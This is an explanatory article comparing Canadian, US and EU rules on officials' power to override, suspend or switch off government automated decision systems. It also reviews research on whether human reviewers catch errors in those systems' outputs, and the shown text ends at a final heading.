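# Government rules requiring that automated decision systems can be overridden or switched off

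## What the rules say and what force they have

An automated decision system is technology that makes a decision about a person or organisation, or helps an official make one. Governments use these systems in deciding who gets a benefit, who may enter the country and which job applicants reach an interview. Since 2019 several governments have adopted rules to keep their own agencies in control of these systems. The rules concern an official's power to reverse a system's output and the agency's ability to run the service without the system or stop using it. The main examples are Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and two memos from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act is legislation that covers some of the same matters.

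### Four different requirements

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes, among its examples of covered systems, one that reviews each benefits application and recommends approval or denial to an officer. Suppose such a system recommends denying a self-employed applicant because it has counted one payment twice. If the officer spots the mistake and grants the benefit, that is an override, meaning that an official replaces the system's output in a single case. The system keeps running, so it may make the same mistake with the next self-employed applicant, and a less attentive officer may miss it.

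Suppose the office then finds the same mistake in hundreds of files. It can suspend the system, which means to stop using it until someone fixes the fault. If nobody can fix it, the office can discontinue the system, or just its AI function, because it does not meet the rules. In either case, applications keep arriving and someone has to decide them. The fallback is the staff, procedures and tools that deliver the service while the system is off. An office that has let its caseworkers go may be unable to switch the system off in practice, even if it has full legal power to do so.

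A rule can require human review, a fallback plan or an end to the use of bad systems without requiring the others. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes the right to human intervention as a right to have a person review, case by case, a significant decision that a machine made alone, with the possibility of a different result. Someone who wins such a review gets a new decision, but the system stays on. A fallback rule can also stand alone, because an office needs a plan for a power cut even if nobody doubts the system's accuracy. A government can also order agencies to stop using bad systems and leave them to work out who will then do the work.

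### The instruments and their present status

Canada's directive is the oldest of the main instruments. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) traces it to a 2017 white paper by Michael Karlin, an employee of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, who then got the job of drafting the rules. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee responsible for federal spending and administration, and the Secretariat is the department that serves it. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and compliance became mandatory on 1 April 2020 for systems that departments developed or bought after that date.

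The text has changed several times since. The Secretariat at first reviewed it every six months and now does so every two years. Amendments followed the third review in 2023 and the fourth in 2025. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports that systems that predated 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to meet the amended version, a deadline that has now passed.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also has the widest definition of the systems to be controlled. Its 2023 text defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". This covers simple rules-based software as well as machine learning, and a system is still covered if an officer signs the final decision. The American memos apply only to AI. A scoring tool that caseworkers wrote by hand from their experience of past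 files could therefore fall under the Canadian rules but not the American ones, even if it made the same mistakes as an AI tool.

In the United States, Executive Order 13960 of 2020 set principles for federal agencies' use of AI. The current memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still directs agencies to keep their AI trustworthy, secure and accountable in accordance with that order. An earlier OMB memo, M-24-10 of March 2024, turned general principles into procedures. It required minimum practices (tests, assessments, monitoring and human oversight) for AI that it classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

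The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded M-24-10 after about a year, on 3 April 2025, and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo has a single category, high-impact AI, for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for those uses. Most of the memo is about adopting AI faster and with less bureaucracy, but it explicitly requires agencies to stop high-impact uses that fail to comply.

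The EU's 2024 AI Act will require providers and users of high-risk systems to meet duties that include human oversight, technical documentation and standards of accuracy. Etemad lists employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

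That leaves the Canadian directive and M-25-21 as the main instruments whose duties already apply. The table compares them with the four requirements. It shows two versions of the Canadian directive, the 2023 text and a draft that officials circulated during the fourth review, because they differ on these points. The draft is the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The impact levels run from I (little effect) to IV (very high effect), and a department finds its system's level by completing a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

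| Instrument | Override | Suspend | Discontinue | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, 2023 text | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | No express duty | No express duty | Continuity plans at the higher levels, in case the system is unavailable |
| Canada's directive, November 2024 draft | Humans can override the system at every level | No express duty, but departments must correct problems they find | No express duty | Clause removed |
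| M-25-21, for high-impact AI | Human oversight and intervention; human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Agencies must have a plan to stop use until the AI complies | Agencies must cease use if they cannot properly reduce the risk | No express duty; a fail-safe against significant harm, when practicable |

The Treasury Board's final text may differ from the draft. It probably kept the fallback provision that the draft removed. The clause numbers Mabkhout cites from the 2025 version leave room for two clauses between staff training and legal advice. The 2023 text had two there, on continuity and security, while the draft had only the security clause. There is less doubt about human involvement, since Mabkhout confirms that a human must still make the final decision at levels III and IV.

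Canada and the United States have gone in nearly opposite directions. The Canadian texts concentrate on the individual decision and, at least in 2023, on keeping the service running. Departments must monitor a system's results, but neither version requires them to switch off a system that keeps failing. OMB does require agencies to switch systems off, and it distinguishes a temporary stop from a permanent one, although it uses the word "discontinue" for the temporary kind. M-25-21 does not expressly require agencies to keep people and procedures ready to take over. Its closest provision requires them to "safely discontinue" a non-compliant use, but "safely" would have to be read very broadly to include that duty.

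The gap may matter less than it seems, because the Office of Management and Budget applies its requirements to the AI functionality, not to the whole information system around it. A benefits agency could turn off a risk score and keep its case files, forms and payment software, although its officers might not be able to work through the caseload without the score.

### Who can enforce the rules

A Treasury Board directive binds departments much as an employer's standing instructions bind staff. Mabkhout sees a strong incentive to comply, because departments need the Treasury Board's approval to fund their operations and non-compliance could cost them money. But the sanctions apply only within the federal government. In Mabkhout's reading, only the assistant deputy minister in charge would probably be held responsible for a breach, and only if someone decided to penalise it. The 2023 text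 had a section on consequences, which allowed any measure the Treasury Board thought appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 draft removed that section.

Supervision is internal too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer both oversees departments' compliance and helps them answer the questionnaire, according to the Secretariat's guide to it, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

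Some evidence suggests that this arrangement produces slow compliance. The federal AI register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, but Mabkhout counted only 32 published impact assessments in 2026, and suspects that the directive's soft legal status is part of the reason. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall by an unknown amount, because the register includes systems that departments are still studying or building and others that play no part in decisions about people. Still, 32 is a low number for an assessment that has been compulsory since the first version of the directive.

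Canadian courts will not enforce directives themselves, because they regard them as internal administrative norms. They do review the individual decisions that officials make under a directive, and can intervene against bad faith, discrimination or unreasonableness. They can also intervene where an official has applied a directive so mechanically as to give up the discretion that the law conferred. Some scholars Mabkhout cites see a similar danger in automated systems that steer officials towards particular results. This argument could help the self-employed applicant if the officer had simply accepted the system's recommendation. But success would not in itself oblige the department to turn the system off, because the argument challenges only that decision.

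The federal government is not planning a general AI statute that would change this. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in Parliament in January 2025, and in June 2026 the government confirmed that it would pursue targeted measures instead. Some provinces have gone further and passed laws for their own public sectors. As of July 2026, according to Etemad, Ontario's AI provisions still lacked the regulations needed to bring them into effect, and Manitoba's act had received assent only the month before.

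M-25-21 is also an instruction from one part of government to another. In a footnote, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) limits the memo to agencies' own use of AI and says it creates no rights or duties for members of the public. Congress required a memo of this kind in the AI in Government Act of 2020, but OMB has wide discretion over its contents. OMB rescinded the previous memo, M-24-10, with a single sentence in the new one. Agencies answer for compliance to OMB, which answers to the President.

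The EU Act has more force. It is legislation, so neither an agency nor the office that supervises agencies can set it aside by changing policy, and regulators outside the body that runs the system can enforce it. Its present weakness is its timetable, since legislators can also postpone their own rules, as the Digital Omnibus shows.

If the applicant in the benefits office wants their own case corrected, both the Canadian and American rules help. The Canadian department must tell the applicant how to challenge the decision, and the American agency must, when appropriate, offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

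Neither the Canadian nor the US instrument gives applicants a right to demand that a system be stopped. In Canada they can complain, and under the 2024 draft the department would have to record complaints and use the records to find and correct faults. In the United States they can send feedback if the agency has provided for it, and the agency must take that feedback into account. Under both instruments, the agency or the central office above it decides whether to switch the system off. An applicant who wants a court to order a shutdown would need to find that right in another law, such as the statute that governs the benefit or a prohibition on discrimination.

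## Deciding whether a system is covered

An agency that runs a system has to override, suspend or discontinue it only if the rules cover that system. The agency is also the first to decide whether they do. In both countries, the agency decides by answering a short series of questions about the technology and the role it plays in decisions.

### The American test

An American official first checks whether the system meets M-25-21's definition of AI, which comes from a defence statute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds guidance on how to read that definition. All forms of machine learning count, including generative AI, and no system is too simple to qualify. OMB excludes "systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats clerical steps such as copying figures from one form to another.

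Two tools that look identical can be classified differently depending on how they were made. Suppose caseworkers in two offices use the same scorecard, which adds three points if the applicant is self-employed and two for a recent change of address. In one office, senior staff chose the points from experience. In the other, an analyst derived them from past cases with a statistical regression. The analyst's scorecard is probably AI and the senior staff's is not, although both would give every applicant the same score.

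If the system is AI, the official checks how the agency uses its output. The AI is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. Because the test says "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", AI that produces a score can qualify even if officers also weigh other evidence. It can also qualify if an officer signs the decision, since OMB treats AI as potentially high-impact with or without human oversight.

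The memo does not define "principal", and most disputes will probably be about that word. A sensible official would check whether officers have other evidence in front of them and how often they depart from the score. If officers follow the score in 98 files out of 100 and rarely open the supporting documents, the agency would struggle to call it background information. OMB accepts elsewhere in the memo that AI can create risks when it merely informs a decision, but it does not require the minimum practices for such uses.

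The memo also lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing medical conditions, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risks posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country and screening applicants for federal jobs. The benefits category covers applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. A use not on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition.

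An agency can rebut the presumption with a determination, a written finding that a particular use does not meet the definition. An "appropriate agency official" makes the finding and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who oversees the agency's use of AI. The memo does not require the Chief AI Officer to approve the finding, although only that officer can waive the minimum practices. The Chief AI Officer can reopen a determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, as far as law and government policy allow. These safeguards already matter because agencies reclassified some of their systems around the April 2026 deadline.

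The memo is unclear about whether an agency must document its decision that a listed use is not covered. It calls for written documentation whenever an official finds that a use in a listed category falls short of the definition. But the introduction to the list applies the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, so an agency could decide that its score is not a principal basis, conclude that the presumption never arose and write nothing down. Requiring documentation is the better reading, since the presumption would otherwise have very little effect, but an agency that read the memo the other way would publish no reasons for anyone to challenge.

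A high-impact use is exempt from the minimum practices if it is a pilot limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The agency must still let people opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice, and must apply the minimum practices "where practicable". A pilot can affect real applicants, and OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. While the exemption lasts, the agency does not have to discontinue the AI just because it has skipped a practice that was not practicable.

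The memo does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. This exclusion depends on the system, not the agency, so the Department of Defense would normally have to apply the minimum practices to an AI tool that screens applicants for its civilian jobs. Intelligence agencies, however, are exempt from the high-impact rules whatever the system does, but OMB encourages them to follow the practices.

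### The Canadian test

To be covered, a system must meet all five conditions in the Government of Canada's scope guide, which are more about the decision than the technology. The system must belong to a department subject to the directive, date from after 1 April 2020, play a part in an administrative decision, assist or replace human judgment, and affect real clients.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. The most important institution it does not cover is the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded because of the statute that created it. The agency collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit, so many decisions about people's money fall outside the directive. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. According to Mabkhout, the current text encourages institutions outside the directive to follow it as good practice.

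A system from before 1 April 2020 comes under the directive only if the department significantly modifies it. Significant modifications include improving the system's analytical capabilities, changing the group of clients it affects, and using it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a straightforward move to cloud hosting do not count. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly changes what the model can do or how it works.

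Mabkhout, who works from the 2025 text, still treats unmodified systems from before April 2020 as exempt, despite the June 2026 deadline that Etemad reports for systems that predated June 2025. A department could therefore run a 2018 system indefinitely without an impact assessment. It also has a reason not to improve the system, since a major upgrade would bring it under the directive.

An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A decision to open an investigation into a person's conduct counts as one. The directive at first covered only services to clients outside government, as Mabkhout notes, but it now protects federal employees too.

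The system must also assist or replace an official's judgment. The Government of Canada sets a low threshold for this, and software that summarises a client's file for the officer deciding on eligibility meets it. Under M-25-21, the same software would be high-impact only if its summary served as a principal basis for the decision.

The directive also covers rules-based software if people drew on their experience and discretion to write the rules. It does not cover plain calculations or straightforward criteria that come directly from a law or regulation. For example, if a regulation restricts a programme to adults, a system that rejects applicants under 18 is not covered. Neither is a check that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, because that is clerical.

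Canada's directive exempts research and tests on sample data, but it covers a pilot if the outputs contribute to decisions about even a few real clients. A small trial that a Chief AI Officer could exempt in the United States would therefore have to comply in Canada. National security systems are outside the directive, as they are outside the US rules, but the Government of Canada asks departments that use them in administrative decisions to meet every requirement that would not harm national security.

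### How Canada scores a system

Once M-25-21 classes a use as high-impact, all the minimum practices apply. In Canada, the duties depend on the impact level. A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the second result.

The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Questions about the data account for 55 of those points and questions about the impact of the decision for 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. The department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of those 77 points, and nothing otherwise.

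The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level. Up to 25% is level I, 26–50% is level II, 51–75% is level III and anything higher is level IV.

A system with a risk score of 90 is at level III, because 90 is 53% of 169. If the department scores 62 on the questions about reducing risk, it just passes the 80% mark. The system's risk score then falls to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to level II. With a score of 61 on those questions, the system would stay at level III.

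A single point can therefore change what the department has to do. At level III a human must make the final decision, and under the 2023 text the head of the department had to approve the system before it could operate. Neither rule applied at level II. Both levels require a review by outside experts, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* exempts only level I.

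If a department does not know the answer to a question in the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This instruction is strict on the questions about reducing risk, because the department gets little or no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. But it is lenient on the questions about risk, which makes it hard to defend. A department that knows little about a vendor's model or the data behind it may get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found problems.

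A system that helps to run a benefits programme can be placed at the lowest level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage work on benefit claims give it a risk score of 30 and put it at level I, where the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify clients. The score may have been right, because the tool helped to prioritise claims and officers handled any recalculation. But it came from an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials have changed both the questions and the scoring method over the years, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

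### One debt system under both sets of rules

Suppose a federal benefits agency has a system that compares its payments with income records, works out who was overpaid and sends them a notice demanding repayment. Staff devised the system's rules. One rule spreads a self-employed person's annual income evenly over 12 months, so the system may find an overpayment in January for someone who earned nearly everything in the summer. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income in a similar way. Later the agency adds a fraud score from a model trained on past cases.

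The table shows how the rules would probably treat several versions of this system, assuming that the rules bind the agency and, for Canada, that the system was new after 1 April 2020.

| Version of the system | M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates debts with a formula from the statute | Outside, because it is not AI | Outside, because it replaces no judgment |
| Calculates debts with rules that staff devised | Outside, because it is not AI | Covered |
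| Adds a learned fraud score that largely decides who gets a penalty | The score is high-impact; the debt rules are still outside | Covered |
| Uses the score only to choose which files officers examine first | The agency can argue that the score is not high-impact | Covered |
| Tries out the score on a small number of real claimants | Exempt from the minimum practices if the agency meets the pilot conditions | Covered |

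The averaging rule could produce thousands of false debts without triggering any duty under M-25-21, because the software does not use machine learning. Another law might still require the agency to stop. In Canada the averaging rule counts as staff judgment, so the department would have to assess the system, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a notice, but it would have no express duty to switch the system off. If the government wrote the averaging rule into a regulation, the notices would be just as wrong, but the directive would probably no longer cover the system.

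In the United States, adding the fraud score would bring only that part of the system under the OMB memo. Fraud detection and benefit penalties are both on OMB's list, so the agency would have to discontinue the score if it did not comply with the minimum practices. The agency could keep sending notices based on the averaging rule, which is still outside the memo, so it might end up switching off the less harmful part of the system. In Canada, adding the score would upgrade the system's analytical capabilities, which would bring even a 2018 version of the debt system under the directive.

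The agency might change its description of the score from "determines which claimants receive a penalty" to "helps officers decide which files to examine first". If officers then investigate each file with an open mind, the risk has fallen and a determination may be justified. But if they have time for only the top 200 files and impose a penalty in nearly all of them, the score still largely determines who is penalized. If the agency made a determination based on the new wording, it would no longer have to follow the minimum practices or discontinue the score for breaching them, even though its officers might be working exactly as before. The Canadian directive would still cover the score, though the new wording might help the department get a lower impact level.

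### How much the rules should cover

The argument for narrow coverage is that the minimum practices take staff time. They include testing before launch, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, continuing monitoring and user training. The Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to keep these efforts proportionate to the expected risk and avoid redundant work. If officials had to do all this for every spam filter and spreadsheet, they would have less time for the systems that can ruin someone's finances, and they might come to treat the paperwork as a formality. Human-written rules are also easier to inspect. Anyone who reads the averaging rule can see what is wrong with it, while a fault in a learned model may not be visible in any single line of code.

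*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper about the public lists that some governments keep of their algorithms, cites arguments for a broader definition. Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana warn that a definition without rule-based automation would leave out scoring and eligibility systems that can carry substantial risks. Murad argues that transparency should apply to the whole decision-making system, not just to the algorithm in the narrow technical sense. Both arguments concern registers, but they are at least as strong for rules requiring that systems can be overridden or switched off. A false debt notice does the same harm when a human wrote the rule behind it, and a readable rule protects people only if someone with the power to change it reads it.

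Wide coverage can fail too, because agencies may ignore the rules. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* also reports Nieuwenhuizen's finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Canadian departments have published few impact assessments, which suggests a similar problem.

Still, the argument about cost supports only part of the American approach. The principal basis test is at least meant to focus on the decisions where AI matters most. The exclusion of human-written rules has little to do with risk, since it depends on how the software was built and not on how it affects people. Canada deals with cost mainly through its impact levels, so minor systems are covered but few requirements apply to them. OMB could do something similar by keeping the principal basis test and dropping the exclusion. Agencies would then have to examine the debt-notice system but could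 still ignore the spam filter.

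## Giving officials the power to override, and testing whether they use it

Once an agency accepts that the rules cover its system, it must decide who can reject the system's output in an individual case, and at what point. The rules differ a good deal on this, but none requires much proof that officials notice bad outputs. The research suggests that officials often miss them.

### What the rules demand

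Canada's 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision only at levels III and IV, where the department must also build specific points of human intervention into the process. A system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, which the Government of Canada assessment of the workload tool for benefit claims expressly allows. The text contains no express power to override, presumably on the assumption that an officer who makes the final decision can depart from the recommendation. Applicants at the lower levels have whatever recourse the programme already offers.

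The Government of Canada draft of November 2024 would have added the power to override at every level. Systems at levels I and II could still decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance. At levels III and IV, officials would also have to review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would record and act on overrides, unexpected impacts and complaints. If ten officers each override a denial because the system counted a payment twice, someone who reads the records together can see that the software has a fault.

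The version in force since 2025 probably includes the duty to record overrides, though the evidence is indirect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guide to the impact questionnaire, dated October 2025, cites clauses of the current directive by number, and several of the numbers fit the draft better than the 2023 text. For example, there is a second reporting clause, which the draft introduced. The clause on gender-based analysis is two places later than in 2023, and the draft's new clause on recording overrides would account for one of those places. The numbering does not show whether the express power to override at levels I and II survived. Mabkhout's account of the current text settles only levels III and IV, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) cites the 2023 text for the rule on those levels. A department with a level II system would be wise to build in an override anyway,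 since adding one later would cost more.

In the United States, section 4(b)(v) of M-25-21 requires human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for high-impact uses. OMB does not specify what the human must be able to do. An agency might have an officer approve each denial, or have a supervisor read a weekly report and step in if something looks odd. It could argue that either is suitable, but only the first gives the self-employed applicant a chance of an override before the denial goes out.

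Section 4(b)(vi) requires agencies to offer human review and an appeal, which they can do through an existing appeals process. This helps only people who ask for it, and an applicant who doesn't know that the system counted a payment twice may assume the denial is correct.

The earlier memo, M-24-10, also required agencies that used rights-impacting AI to offer people a convenient way to opt out in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The duty did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crime, and a Chief AI Officer could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. OMB dropped the general opt-out in M-25-21 and kept a weaker one for pilots. An opt-out means that the agency needs some staff who can decide a case by hand, though it does not help officials spot errors.

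Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act is the most detailed of these provisions, although it will not apply before December 2027. Suppliers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". An agency's overseers could have all of these abilities and never use them.

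The United Kingdom now relies more on review after the decision. The earlier law let organisations leave a significant decision entirely to a machine only for a contract, with legal authorisation or with the person's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these limits. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before the bill passed, explains that organisations may make such decisions more widely if people can make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Ministers can also make regulations about when human involvement counts as meaningful.

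Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, distinguishes two functions of human review in UK data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and organisations must also provide it as part of complying with the law. If a council's staff approve every recommendation without reading it, its decisions may count as solely automated even though a person signed each one. The ICO's assessment of its own draft guidance cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

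### What a usable override needs

Poland gave officials the formal power to override an algorithm's decisions, but very little else. Between 2014 and 2019, its public employment offices used the algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined what support a person could get. Client advisers supervised the system and could change the category.

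The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override the system. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to tell whether they suited the person being advised. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

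Advisers changed the category in 0.58% of cases in 2014, according to Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the rules on collecting data for profiling had to be set out in a statute, and the government abandoned the system the next year. The objection would have applied even if the advisers had corrected every mistake.

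An officer first needs clear authority to override the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that the job's task description explicitly say that the officer can do so. Such wording would have made it harder for a Polish manager to ban overrides informally. The checklist also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator pause the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and has no legal force of its own, but it is far more concrete than the binding rules.

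In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority starts from European guidance that an organisation cannot escape the law on automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement". The guidance also requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Competence depends partly on subject knowledge. An officer who has never assessed a self-employed person's income will struggle to see what the system got wrong, even with good software training. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes that impact assessments also cover the overseer's moral character, which an agency would find much harder to assess fairly than competence.

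Officers also need enough time, which a manager can calculate. Suppose an officer gets 60 files in a seven-hour shift, or seven minutes a file. If it takes 15 minutes to open the bank records and check for double counting, the officer can check at most 28 files and has to sign the other 32 unchecked. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. The limit helps only if the manager bases it on how long a proper check takes, not on how many files arrive each day.

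The officer needs to see the evidence as well as the score. Research is mixed on whether it also helps to explain how the system reached its result. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the clinicians got a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, they chose the right treatment significantly less often. Other researchers have found that simple explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is difficult. An agency would therefore have to test an explanation on its own officers, with some wrong outputs included, to find out whether it helps them. In the self-employed applicant's case, a dated list of the payments the system counted would probably be more useful than a paragraph on which factors mattered most, because the officer could see the duplicate.

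The interface should make rejecting an output about as easy as accepting it. Many offices would naturally design a screen where accepting takes one click but overriding requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Each step is reasonable, but together they encourage busy officers to accept. Record-keeping adds to the work of overriding. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, asks organisations to log each challenge or override and the considerations behind the final decision. An agency could reduce the imbalance by using short codes for common override reasons and asking officers to justify a random selection of acceptances too.

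Finally, officers must be able to override the system without being penalized. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override because the system may later turn out to have been right. An officer who wrongly accepts a denial can blame the system, but one who wrongly overrides it is solely responsible for the mistake. Performance targets can also discourage overrides, even without any threat of discipline. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme could in theory reject automated debt notices, but management rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review. An agency that wants overrides should leave them out of individual productivity measures, or give extra credit for the time they take.

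### How well officials catch errors

Even in good conditions, people tend to be influenced by the output they are supposed to check. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately supplied wrong outputs. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among inexperienced readers, from 80% to 20%.

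Reading mammograms is very different from assessing benefit claims, and the participants knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Still, they were specialists doing a familiar task, and they could check the wrong suggestions against the image, whereas a benefits officer looking at a fraud score has no comparable image to check.

A 2025 study for the European Commission is closer to administrative work. According to the EDPS, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, and also held interviews and workshops. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias, and showed recommendations to some participants but not others. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put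 their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

The result is a serious problem for rules that rely on overseers to prevent discrimination, though it may have been predictable. An overseer who sees one loan application at a time is unlikely to notice that the system rejects women slightly more often than similar men, because each rejection may look reasonable alone. The agency would have to look for that pattern in its totals. An override is better suited to errors that show up in a single file, such as a payment counted twice. The study's participants worked on commercial decisions. Public officials may care more about fair treatment, but they also work for employers with budgets and targets.

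Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Workers there screen calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that the child will later be removed from home. A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reconstructed the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

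The workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which were apparently often enough to make a bad score look implausible.

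A second study of the county found that its workers also corrected for bias to some extent. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9%. The workers told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. This finding seems to conflict with the Commission's results, but the Allegheny workers had long experience of the task and information that the algorithm lacked.

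The Allegheny findings have limits. In the study of the faulty scores, the researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the model's intended output, but that output could also be a poor guide to what was happening in the home. They showed that workers followed wrong scores less often, but workers may still have followed many of them. The faulty scores also date from the tool's early years, when many workers could remember screening calls without it. A county that hired all its staff after introducing the tool might get a different result.

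### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green (2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm by making bad systems acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict decisions made by machines alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that these policies depend on people reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they mostly cannot do. Yet he argues that the policies give agencies a reason to go ahead with flawed systems. An agency questioned about a risk score can answer that an officer always has the last word, which moves the discussion away from whether it should use the score at all.

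The rule can also leave the officer with the blame. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs responsibility for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a benefits office wrongly denies 400 people and each file has an officer's name on it, the denials look like 400 human errors rather than a fault in the system.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a related mistake in *Humans in the Loop*. They call it the MABA-MABA trap, after an old engineering phrase about what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers worried about an algorithm's weaknesses add a human and expect each to supply what the other lacks. But the combination can have the weaknesses of both, because the human slows the machine down and the machine makes it harder for the human to consider the individual case.

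The Allegheny result is evidence against the strongest version of Green's first claim. Some officials, in some conditions, can tell when a score is wrong, and without them the county would have acted on more of the faulty scores. The result is much weaker evidence against his second claim. Whether the workers caught errors has no bearing on whether the county should have been scoring families at all, and an agency with far worse oversight than Allegheny's could cite the study to defend its own system.

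Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case. The EDPS takes a similar view and adds that no amount of oversight can make a system acceptable if it is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights. In a later checklist, it advises that if a system needs frequent intervention to work properly, the organisation should fix the problem before putting it into service.

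None of the rules described above goes as far as Green proposes. Canada requires outside experts to review systems above level I before launch, but it does not require them to test whether officers can find the system's mistakes. M-25-21 requires agencies to train and assess the people who work with high-impact AI. An agency could run such a test as part of that work, but OMB does not require it to. Without such a test, Green's criticism is hard to answer, because the agency is relying on a safeguard whose performance it has never measured.

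### Why an override rate proves little

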